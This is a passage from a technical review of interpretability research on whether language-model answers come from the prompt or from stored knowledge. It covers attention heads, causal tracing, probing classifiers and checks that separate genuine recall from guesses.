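Another problem with the prompts was that the true answer was part of the subject's name in 62.3% of the GPT-2 set. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a separate replication, gives "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" as examples. A model can answer "Honda" by repeating a word from the prompt, without having learned anything about the Aviator.

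Campregher and colleagues divided the prompts accordingly and strengthened the heads by a factor of 10:

| GPT-2 small | Prompts | True answer | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the subject's name | 6,229 | 71% | not given in the text |
| Answer not in the name | 3,771 | 23% | 45% |

True answers average about 53% over all 10,000 prompts, close to the 50% in the original study. This average doesn't show how much of the improvement came from names like "Honda Aviator".

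Copy suppression fits this pattern. The researchers strengthened attention only to the position of the planted word. If that word is "Toyota", the heads make "Toyota" less likely, while other heads can still copy "Honda" from the subject's name. When the name doesn't contain the answer, the model has to get it from somewhere else, and GPT-2 small often produced a word that was neither the true answer nor the planted one.

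The 23% figure may also be low because GPT-2 small never learned some of the facts in the 3,771 prompts, so strengthening a recall head could not have produced them. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that the model could complete without the false sentence, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true word was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. The true-sentence test doesn't depend on whether the model learned the fact, because the prompt provides the answer.

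Pythia-6.9B seems to recall more. Only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts contained the answer in the subject's name, and the gap between those prompts and the rest was much smaller. On the other 7,145, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Some of these answers probably came from the weights once the planted word no longer interfered, but that doesn't mean the strengthened heads retrieved them.

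This is a serious problem for source labels. Labelling answers by whether they match the planted word marks "Honda" as "memory", even if the model copied it from the other end of the same sentence. A detector trained on such answers might learn to distinguish copying a subject from copying an object. Researchers can avoid this fairly easily by discarding every prompt in which the remembered answer is part of the question. This would exclude the example that Yu and colleagues give from CounterFact, about who created the "Apple A5".

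A detector that treats strong activity in L10H7 as a sign of memory would have the opposite problem with true sentences. The head attends to a word the model is about to repeat, so it could be most active when other heads are copying the answer from the prompt.

### Different wording, different topics

Part of the 96% copying rate arises because the prompt repeats the same sentence almost word for word. Campregher and colleagues changed only the grammar of the planted sentence, so that it read "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." Without any change to the heads, GPT-2 small then gave the true answer to 2,186 of 10,000 prompts, up from 412. When the planted sentence and the one the model had to complete both followed a pattern that began "Many people know", it gave the true answer to only 10.

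Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" True answers rose from 5% to 49.8%, about the same increase as from strengthening the two heads. With both changes, the model gave 2,751 true answers and 175 planted ones. True answers were therefore 64% of all 4,329 responses. The paper reports 94% because it excludes more than 1,300 answers that matched neither word.

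The capital-city prompts are just as sensitive. In *Memory vs. Context?*, switching between the question format and a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate of planted answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but the same kind of text lowered it by as much as 38.8 points in one of the Ministral models.

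These changes affect which answers a model gives, and they can also change the roles of individual heads. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b and compared the effects for one-sentence contradictions and coherent false paragraphs. Removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the false capital given in the prompt by 0.13 when the contradiction was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when it was a paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence case reversed direction in this way.

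Topic has a similar influence. Campregher and colleagues sorted their prompts by type of subject and type of answer, and found that the type of answer mattered far more. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength, but each continued to favour either the planted word or the true one. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 favoured the planted word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search for important heads across all the prompts at once could easily have missed it.

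The mix of topics also affected the main result for GPT-2 small. More than half of the prompts used for that model were about vehicles or about computers and electronics, where product names usually start with the company's name. Dotsinski and colleagues found that strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made true answers the majority only in those two categories and in internet and telecom. In every other category, the model still mostly gave the planted word.

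Newer models may not have such specialised heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the planted word and several that weakly favoured the true one. Adjusting them raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether the function was spread over more heads or the logit lens, which they had used to find the heads, was missing something.

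### Heads found with and without a passage

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for the two kinds of head in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models by comparing prompts with a false passage and prompts with no passage. The false passages came from NQ-Swap, the collection of substituted passages based on the work of Longpre and colleagues. The researchers used a method called relevance propagation, which starts from the score of an answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the parts that produced it. They gave each head the value

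*D* = average relevance to the planted answer, with the false passage − average relevance to the true answer, with no passage

Kahardipraja and colleagues labeled the 100 heads with the highest values "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". They counted only positive relevance, so a head had to support an answer to score well on it. This avoids mistaking suppression for recall, but the method would also miss what L10H7 does.

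The two conditions differ in more than the source of the answer, because one prompt contains a document and is much longer than the other. A head that helps the model handle long prompts could therefore have a high *D* without supplying any answer. Ablation gave the labels some support, since removing 20 heads of the relevant kind from Llama 3.1 reduced performance by between 14% and 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had little effect. Some of these tests used true passages, and others used TriviaQA, which the researchers had not used to choose the heads.

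However, removing in-context heads also made the model worse at answering without a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by showing that some of these heads process the question. Their term "in-context" therefore covers interpreting the question as well as taking an answer from the prompt, so activity in such a head is not enough to show that an answer came from the prompt.

The parametric heads probably do more than suppress information. To test this, the researchers recorded the heads' outputs while the model processed an unfinished sentence about one person, such as "John Backus was born in", and inserted them into a question about someone else's occupation. When asked about the actress Helena Bonham Carter, Llama 3.1 answered "computer scientist", Backus's occupation. Across the three models, inserting the parametric heads' outputs produced the original person's details about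 30 percentage points more often than inserting the outputs of random heads. Since the unfinished sentence did not state Backus's occupation, the information must have come from the weights.

Kahardipraja and colleagues then built a source detector using 30 to 40 "retrieval heads", which copy words from the prompt. They used the logit lens to score how strongly each head promotes the first token of each candidate answer. A linear probe, trained to output 1 for "prompt" and 0 for "memory", combines these scores into a single number. The probe's area under the ROC curve was 94% to 98% across the three models. This is the chance that a randomly chosen "prompt" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "memory" example, so guessing would give 50%.

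Both classes came from the same false-passage prompts. According to the paper's appendix, the planted answer served as the "prompt" example and the remembered answer as the "memory" example, if each was among the model's ten most likely tokens. This controls for many confounds, because the subject's fame, the wording of the passage and the instruction are identical in the two classes, so a probe can't use them to tell the classes apart.

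But the candidate words still differ. The planted answer is always false and always appears in the passage, while the remembered answer is true and the substitution has removed it. A program could score almost perfectly by searching the passage for the candidate word, without looking inside the model. The high scores show that retrieval heads promote words they can copy. This helps locate a copied word in the passage, and the heads' combined attention picked out the right token 84% to 97% of the time. The scores don't show whether the probe could recognise a remembered answer that also appears in the passage, because the dataset contains only false passages.

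## Classifiers trained on prompts that contradict the model

Kahardipraja and colleagues' probe compares two candidate words within the same prompt, but a more common design compares whole answers. Researchers give a model many false passages, label each answer by whether it matches the passage or what the model learned in training, and train a classifier to predict the label from measurements inside the network. Monea and colleagues did this with the articles in Fakepedia, and Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues did it with one-sentence contradictions in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024).

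### False articles in one hop and two

Monea and colleagues started from 27,610 ParaRel facts and kept the 5,327 for which GPT-2 XL ranked the true object first as the next word. For each fact, they picked the four false objects of the same category to which GPT-2 XL gave the lowest probability, so the model was unlikely to answer with one of them unless it appeared in the prompt.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote paragraphs meant to assert the false facts. In a sample of 100, human annotators judged that 79% asserted the false fact without supporting the true one. Automatic filtering left 6,090 paragraphs, and the figure rose to 97% in a new sample.

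These paragraphs are the one-hop version, which states the false fact directly. One describes iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. In the two-hop version, the model has to combine two statements. For example, a paragraph presents the Wii U system software as a Yahoo product, and its final sentence adds that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. Together they imply the false claim that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano.

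GPT-2 XL gave the planted answer for 36.8% of the one-hop passages but only 4.9% of the two-hop ones. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58.9% and 5.5%. The two-hop results are hard to interpret as a preference for memory, because a model that answers "Apple" may have failed to connect the two statements.

Generated articles, like edited ones, can leak the true answer. The iOS 8 paragraph mentions a partnership between Nintendo and Apple, so a model could copy "Apple" from the passage and its answer would still be labeled "memory".

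### Tracing whole columns at once

The Fakepedia classifier gets its inputs from a modified form of causal tracing, which Monea and colleagues call masked grouped causal tracing, rather than directly from activations. In the corrupted run, they replace the subject's tokens with a special token that normally marks the end of a text, instead of adding noise. In the restored run, they put back the states of all layers at one token position at once, instead of one state at a time. Grouping the layers requires far fewer runs, but it no longer shows which layer matters.

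With *P* for the probability of the answer that the model gave in the clean run, the effect of restoring a position is

*E* = (*P*restored − *P*corrupted) / (*P*clean − *P*corrupted)

Suppose the model answers "Apple" with probability 0.60, corruption lowers this to 0.10, and restoring one position raises it to 0.35. The restoration recovers 0.25 of the 0.50 lost, so the effect is 50%.

The researchers calculated this separately for attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the full vectors. They grouped the positions into six kinds: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, and the same three for the text after it. That gives 18 numbers for each answer.

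Restoring the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, the same position to which Meng and colleagues had traced recall, had a large effect when the models did not give the planted answer. When they did give it, no single position or component stood out. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B showed similar patterns, but in the original LLaMA the effects were spread over more positions for both kinds of answer.

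Monea and colleagues trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on GPT-2 XL's answers to one-hop passages. They used 4,000 answers, half of them "grounded" (their term for answers that follow the passage), and kept a fifth for testing. The classifier was right 92.8% of the time, a result they report only for GPT-2 XL.

A second classifier, which received only the probabilities from the clean and corrupted runs, was right 76.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these probabilities account for about three fifths of the first classifier's improvement over guessing, without any tracing. They measure the model's confidence in its answer and how far that confidence depends on the subject's name. A model may well be more confident when it repeats a word from its prompt or when the subject is famous, so the probabilities could reflect either the answer's source or the subject's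 fame.

### From the model's own answer to a probe

Tighidet and colleagues tailored the contradictions to each of four models, which had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. The model completes a sentence such as "Brazil is located in the continent of", after a description of the kind of answer wanted and one example. Its reply counts as its parametric knowledge even if it is wrong. The researchers drop facts whose subject resembles the answer, such as Princeton University Press and Princeton.
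2. From the objects that fit the same relation, they choose the three that the model considers least likely.
3. They write a prompt that asserts the false fact and then repeats the sentence without its ending, such as "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by".
4. They label the reply by match and discard it if it is neither the planted object nor the model's own earlier answer.
5. Because the models mostly repeated the planted object, the researchers randomly discard "prompt" examples until the two classes are equal. About 10,000 prompts shrink to about 2,000.
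6. They sort the relations into eight groups, such as religion or geography and language. They train on seven groups and test on the eighth, with no similar subjects or objects on both sides.
7. They train a separate linear probe for each layer at each of three places: the planted object, the subject in the second sentence, and the relation in the second sentence. A fourth set of probes reads the first token of the prompt, as a control.

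The probes were most accurate at the relation, the last part of the prompt before the model's answer. The highest accuracy was 87%, in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. Probes on the first token scored about 50%, which is chance.

The 87% is the best result from many combinations of model, layer and position, so it is probably somewhat too high. Accuracy also varied with which "prompt" examples the researchers randomly discarded, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points. When Brink and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its best layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.64 to 0.76, lower than their own probe, which they had trained without contradictions.

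Holding out whole groups of relations controls well for some confounds. For example, a probe that wasn't trained on questions about religion can't score well on them by learning that one religion is usually the planted answer. But every group contains both famous and obscure subjects, and Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects with "memory" answers appeared more often in a large collection of training text than subjects with "prompt" answers. A probe that detects fame could therefore still work on held-out groups.

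The first-token control doesn't exclude fame either. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the first token depend on that token alone, and for most names that token is only a fragment of the name. A better control would be the last token of the subject in the first sentence, where the model has processed the whole name but not the false word. A probe that scored well there would have to be using something about the subject.

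### The losing answer stays in the network

A model may process both the answer in its prompt and the answer stored in its weights, whichever one it gives. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a probe that can search for any chosen name. The researchers mark the name with special tokens, and a small trained addition to the model processes those tokens. The probe then detects whether a hidden state contains information about that name.

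When the passage conflicted with the model's memory, traces of the conflicting knowledge persisted from layer to layer. When several sources agreed, their information accumulated, and the amount accumulated determined how much it influenced the answer. So the model may still have recalled what it learned in training when an answer is labeled "prompt", or been affected by the passage when the label is "memory".

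The study also found that knowledge from the passage and knowledge from the weights move between positions through distinct sets of attention heads. Li and colleagues concluded instead that the most influential heads contribute to both at once. If the heads are distinct, researchers building a detector could in principle compare the activity of the two sets, even when the passage is true. Head activity alone would reveal little about an answer's source if the same heads carry both kinds of knowledge.

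### Choosing the source with an instruction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) told the model which source to use. Each prompt had a false statement and a question, with an instruction between them either to use only the context or to ignore it. If the statement is "The capital of France is London", the correct answer is "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples based on Fakepedia and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions.

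To find where the instruction takes effect, they copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. They then looked for a single direction in the vector after layer 16 that could do the same. If *h* is that vector and *u* is a direction of length 1, the intervention is

*h*new = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

The middle term removes the component of *h* along *u*, and the last term adds a fixed amount along *u*, with *c* = 6 to make the model follow the context and *c* = −6 to make it ignore the context. The rest of *h* is unchanged.

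When Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and used only this setting, the model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. With the same direction, the version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had not trained on the task got 73% right. They also found effective directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

A probe trained on the two kinds of prompt could simply be detecting the instruction. That doesn't fully explain this direction, because steering along it controls the answer even when the prompt contains no instruction. But the researchers selected the direction for its ability to switch between two competing answers. They did not test what value it takes when a model answers a question with no passage or with a true one.

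A single direction also puts the prompt and the weights on one scale, where more reliance on one means less on the other. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) instead uses two dimensions, which can represent text that draws heavily on both.

### What else the classifier could have learned

Brink and colleagues object that detectors trained on contradictions "conflate provenance with conflict resolution". Provenance is where an answer came from, and conflict resolution is the choice between two available answers. When a question is asked without a passage, the answer still has a provenance, but the model has no conflict to resolve. A classifier that detects only how conflicts were resolved could score 100% on contradictions and have no useful signal for such questions.

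A classifier could confuse at least three other properties with source. The table compares how well the designs control for all four. Fakepedia belongs with Tighidet and colleagues here because both label naturally occurring replies to false texts.

| What the classifier might register | Fakepedia and Tighidet and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict is present | Excluded: both classes contain conflicts, though of varying strength | Excluded: both prompts contain the same conflict |
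| One side won | Not excluded: this defines the label | Not excluded: the instruction decides which side should win |
| The planted word is surprising | Partly excluded: all planted words are improbable, but not equally so | Excluded: both prompts contain the same word |
| The text is false | Partly excluded: nearly all the texts are false, but some more obviously than others | Excluded: both prompts contain the same statement |

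The right-hand column is strong evidence because the instruction comes after the false statement. The two runs are identical while the model processes that statement, so nothing it computes at that stage can distinguish them.

A classifier meant to separate "prompt" answers from "memory" answers could easily score well by detecting conflict alone if its "prompt" examples came from false passages and its "memory" examples came from prompts without a passage. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a probe to detect such conflicts, distinguishing passages that contradict a model's remembered answer from passages that support it. On substituted passages and Llama 3 8B, it reached about 90% accuracy, with the best results near layer 14. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation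 Engineering* (2024) found a similar signal in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes two separable clusters of hidden states.

Which answer the model gives is harder to separate from where that answer came from. Zhao and colleagues trained a second probe, on contradictory passages only, to predict whether the model would give the answer in the passage or the one stored in its weights. This probe did best near layer 16. They infer that the model selects an answer after it detects the conflict, but the two probes' best results are only two layers apart, which is weak evidence for that order.

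The probes of Tighidet and colleagues partly predicted the outcome even earlier, at the planted word in the first sentence. At that point the model has not reached the sentence it must complete, so there is no answer yet whose source a probe could detect. The probes must be using something that predicts whether the model will answer from the prompt or from its weights. The model's familiarity with the fact is a likely candidate. Kim, Kim and colleagues note in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that models tend to keep remembered answers they are confident about and to follow the prompt on less familiar facts.

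More contradictory prompts would not settle this, because in each one the label names the source that overrode the other. Researchers would have to train a probe on contradictory prompts and then test it on prompts that don't contradict the model. Tighidet and colleagues leave passages that agree with the model's memory, or are unrelated to it, to future work.

**The improbability of the planted word** can vary a good deal even when researchers always choose the least likely objects. Tighidet and colleagues' prompts include Lyon as the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Connecticut, which is a state rather than a city, as the capital of the Kingdom of Hungary. If a model rejects the most improbable words more often, a probe that detects improbability will partly predict the label. As with fame, researchers could check for this by scoring the probe separately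 on groups of prompts whose planted words are similarly improbable.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, kept the planted word the same and changed the sentence around it. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence places the ridge in the Americas, and the other mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The researchers averaged the model's vectors over many sentences of each kind and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a large multiple of this difference at the planted word raised the share of remembered answers on PopQA from near zero to 66% in Gemma 2 2B.

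That difference can't arise because "Americas" is a rare or odd word, since both sentences contain it. But the comparison doesn't control for surprise in context, relevance or falsehood. "Americas" is more surprising after "Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of" than at the start of a sentence about seeds. Only the first sentence is relevant to the ridge, and what it says is false.

*Parameters vs. Context* detects conflicts between a prompt and a model's weights from changes in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. A probe trained to identify an answer's source could be picking up the same uncertainty, or surprise, instead of the source itself.

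**Recognition that the text is false** would also predict the label if models follow false statements only when they have no internal sign that the statements are false. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Probes trained to detect hallucinations, or the model's own false statements, were right only 51.9% of the time when used to detect conflicts in Falcon-7B from its output scores. This suggests that the signals for hallucination and conflict differ in that model. The result doesn't rule out a signal for false statements in the prompt, because the probes were trained to detect the model's own.

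### Replies that match neither answer

Tighidet and colleagues give some examples of the replies they discarded:

| False statement | Model's earlier answer | Discarded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harney County has its capital city in Taiwan | Oregon | Burns |
| Craiova is located in the continent of India | Europe | Romania |
| Lisa Appignanesi has citizenship of Finland | the UK | France |

Burns is the seat of Harney County, and Craiova is a city in Romania. Neither "Burns" nor "Romania" appears in the prompt, so both replies almost certainly drew on the weights. "Burns" is even a better answer than the one the model gave without the false statement. But the prompt may also have had an influence, because a false statement that names a country instead of a continent could make "Romania" more likely than "Europe".

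Discarding replies that don't exactly repeat one of the two expected words makes the task easier, and the reported accuracy doesn't cover mixed or unexpected answers. It also changes the mix of subjects in the test, because in three of the four models, subjects with discarded replies appeared less often in the training text than subjects with "memory" answers. Monea and colleagues keep such replies but group them with recalled answers.

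*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, shows how much a discarded class can matter. It kept the replies that matched neither answer, which the earlier study had dropped. The researchers examined entropy neurons, a small number of units in the feed-forward part of the last layer that change how evenly a model spreads probability over words, with only a moderate effect on the words' ranking. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons restrain copying from the prompt. The researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average value and checked whether the replies changed category. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons.

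The table shows the share of replies in each category that changed to the planted answer:

| Model | From neither, entropy neurons | From neither, random neurons | From memory, entropy neurons | From memory, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
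| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

In every model except Mistral 7B, the clearest increase in copying came from replies that had matched neither answer. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, remembered answers changed to the planted one less often than they did when the researchers disabled random neurons. If the researchers had discarded the "neither" replies again, they would have missed most of the effect in these models.

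The results support the claim that entropy neurons restrain copying, but not the stronger claim that they generally favour memory over the prompt. The effect is also small, as disabling the neurons in this way changed the category of at most 1% of all replies in any model.

Some replies contain both answers, such as one saying that the document names Toyota as the owner of OneDrive but that Microsoft actually owns it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore scores which answer a model selects separately from whether it points out the conflict in its justification or reasoning. A single source label for the OneDrive reply would be wrong for one of the two names, because "Toyota" came from the prompt and "Microsoft" from memory.

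## Checking that the model remembered the fact at all

A researcher who says that "Microsoft" came from memory in the OneDrive reply is assuming that the model learned who owns OneDrive. The model could instead have guessed, since Microsoft makes a lot of software. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model can complete it with "Sweden" because it learned where Lindgren was born, or because the name sounds Swedish.

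A recalled fact and a guess both come from the weights in a loose sense, because the prompt states neither. But a detector that responds to stored facts may not respond to a guess. If researchers label the guess "memory", they will count the detector's correct lack of response as an error.

### Four checks and their errors

The simplest check is the closed-book test, in which researchers ask the question without any passage. A model can pass by a lucky guess or fail despite having stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured such failures on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where it states the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the right answer. Then they asked four ordinary questions without that text, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played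 their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By this measure GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed at least one of the four questions for about a quarter to a third of the facts. The article text may have helped them work out some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones.

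Asking a model the same question many times doesn't always reveal whether it remembers a fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) found correct answers that a model's internal signals ranked above all the wrong ones, but that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) made such facts easier to recall by training models on their own rare correct answers, without adding new knowledge. A failed closed-book test is therefore weak evidence that an answer came from the prompt.

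Researchers use agreement across paraphrases to catch lucky guesses, but they disagree about how much agreement to require. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats one correct answer among several rewordings as strong evidence of knowledge, because a guess among thousands of cities would rarely be right. This reasoning assumes that guesses are spread across many answers. A model that guesses a country from Lindgren's name will answer "Sweden" however the question is worded, so even complete agreement can't rule out this kind of guess.

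Small changes to a prompt can also make a known fact look unknown. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025), changing the spacing altered which questions a probability-based test classed as unknown to Llama 3.2 3B. Of the questions classed as unknown in either version, only 37% were classed that way in both. Calderon and colleagues found that natural rewording had no significant effect, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the direction of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it.

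The popularity check uses the subject's Wikipedia page views as a rough proxy for how often the training data mentioned it. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), page views had a correlation of only 0.335 with frequency in Wikipedia's text. A famous film may also have a composer whom hardly any text mentions. For films and songs, *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that how often the subject and the answer occur together predicted accuracy better than the popularity of either.

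Low popularity is particularly weak evidence that a recent model hasn't stored a fact. In Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. The difference in recall was larger, as the model recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most viewed.

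If the training text is public, researchers can search it for the fact. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked Wikipedia's mentions of people, places and things, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and then trained models on the text. A search for the name misses these indirect mentions. Adding nicknames to the search brings in uses of "Buffalo" that don't refer to the team, and the share of correct matches fell as low as 27%.

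Even a perfect search of the training data can't show whether the model remembered what it was trained on. The *LMEnt* models answered only about 66% of PopQA questions correctly even when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training data. They learned some facts from fewer than a dozen passages and forgot others that appeared in more than 1,000.

### Separating recall from guesses

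Saynova and colleagues combine several of these checks in PrISM, a procedure for building a test set for one particular model. It applies three criteria to each prompt and prediction:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt asks for a fact, and the prediction is the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace.
2. **Confidence.** The prediction is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings from ParaRel. A prediction that appears for only one rewording counts as a guess.
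3. **No shortcut.** The subject has a page-view score above 1,000, and three filters find no surface cue that could have produced the answer.

The criteria give four cases, here with examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Case | Prompt | Prediction | Examples in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia (correct: Berlin) | 3,282 |
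| Shortcut | Balo Windhair has a citizenship of | Canada | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Shibuya-kei, that was created in | Japan | 1,322 |

Exact recall also requires the prediction to be correct. The 1,322 examples are rewordings of only 191 facts.

One filter checks whether the subject's name contains the answer, the problem Ortu and colleagues had with "Honda Aviator". Another asks the model in which country or city the name is common, and flags the prediction if it is among the top ten replies. The last filter replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It". If the original prediction is still in the top ten, the rest of the prompt's wording may have produced it without the subject.

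A model can give a confident and consistent answer without having stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues showed this with invented people, whose names they took from an online generator after checking that none exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-2 XL can't have learned the citizenship of one of these people, Balo Windhair, in training, yet "Canada" was among its top three predictions for five different wordings.

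The made-up names also show that the filters miss some shortcuts. In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL made a confident prediction about a made-up subject and no filter flagged it. For example, it gave "philosophy" as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer", probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers left these cases out of the shortcut set, but similar predictions about real subjects could get into the exact-recall set. That set includes the prediction that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname.

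### What the checks found in CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues also examined the 1,209 CounterFact records that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, on which Meng and colleagues had based their account of recall. The filters flagged 510 as probable shortcuts: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Another check found 365 records whose subjects fell below the popularity threshold, so the model was unlikely to have memorized those facts.

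The two groups share 172 records, so together they cover 703. Of the rest, 28 seem to have no popularity score. That leaves 478, or 40%, as probable exact recall.

Both the 510 and the 478 are uncertain. The model may have remembered the fact in a flagged record even though a shortcut was available. The name filter applied to 205 records about people and flagged 175 of them. Since most French people have French names, a filter this broad will catch many facts that the model really learned. Some of the 478 may also be guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so the researchers couldn't test for guesswork.

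A few records are unsuitable. One kind of prompt says that somebody "professionally plays the sport of ice", so a model can predict "hockey" without knowing who the player is. Another has to be completed with a language that Louis Bonaparte did *not* use, but the dataset counts "French" as correct. In 22 records, adding noise to the subject's name made the answer more likely, which is hard to explain if the model was using the name to look up a fact.

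### Causal tracing, case by case

Saynova and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on 1,000 GPT-2 XL examples of each case, measuring each effect as a share of the probability lost.

Only exact recall had a clear peak where Meng and colleagues found one, in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. For guesses and generic text, the important states were in late layers at the prompt's last token. For shortcuts, no position was decisive. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the subject's name. The probability of the prediction fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. It hardly fell for shortcuts.

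They then traced a mixture of 330 recalled facts, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The peak at the subject's last token reappeared, even though two thirds of the examples were shortcuts and guesses, which don't clearly show it when traced separately. A researcher who saw only the mixture could conclude that factual answers in general depend on those feed-forward layers. That conclusion would hold only for the recalled facts, and a source detector built on it could fail to flag "memory" answers that were guesses.

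The cases also differ in how well known their subjects are. The recalled facts concern well-known subjects, the guesses concern obscure ones, and the shortcut examples concern subjects that don't exist. Some of the difference in tracing results may therefore reflect how familiar the name is. Familiarity may also have helped a classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained to identify the four cases from tracing results, which was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Comparing recalled and guessed facts about the same subjects would be a better test.

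Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that wrong answers based on a strong but misleading association from training involve much the same internal processes as recall. The two results may be compatible, because a model can't have learned any association with Balo Windhair beyond what the parts of the name suggest. But if Cheang and colleagues are right, tracing won't separate every false memory from a true one.

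### What 400 guesses do to a score

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 answers labelled "memory" and 1,000 labelled "prompt". The "prompt" labels are all correct, but the model guessed 400 of the "memory" answers from names or wording. One detector outputs "memory" for every answer that was truly recalled and for no others. Another outputs "memory" whenever the model is confident.

Suppose also that the model is confident in 580 of the 600 recalled answers, 370 of the 400 guesses and 200 of the "prompt" answers. The "prompt" answers might be less confident because their passages contradict what the model learned.

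| Detector | "Memory" labels matched | "Prompt" labels matched | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy without the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True recall | 600 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Confidence | 950 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 87.5% | 88.3% |

With the faulty labels, the confidence detector scores 7.5 points higher than the other detector, but when the guesses are removed, it scores almost 12 points lower. A research group choosing between the two on the original test set would pick the confidence detector, even though it carries no information about whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights.

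A perfect recall detector would score 1 − *g*/2, where *g* is the share of answers labeled "memory" that were actually guesses. In CounterFact, 60% of the records failed a check or lacked a popularity score. If all of them were guesses, which is surely too pessimistic, a perfect detector would score 70%.

Researchers could report a detector's score separately for "memory" answers that pass checks like PrISM's and for those that fail. If the detector does equally well on both, it is probably detecting something that recall and guessing share.

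### Recalled alone, but not beside a passage

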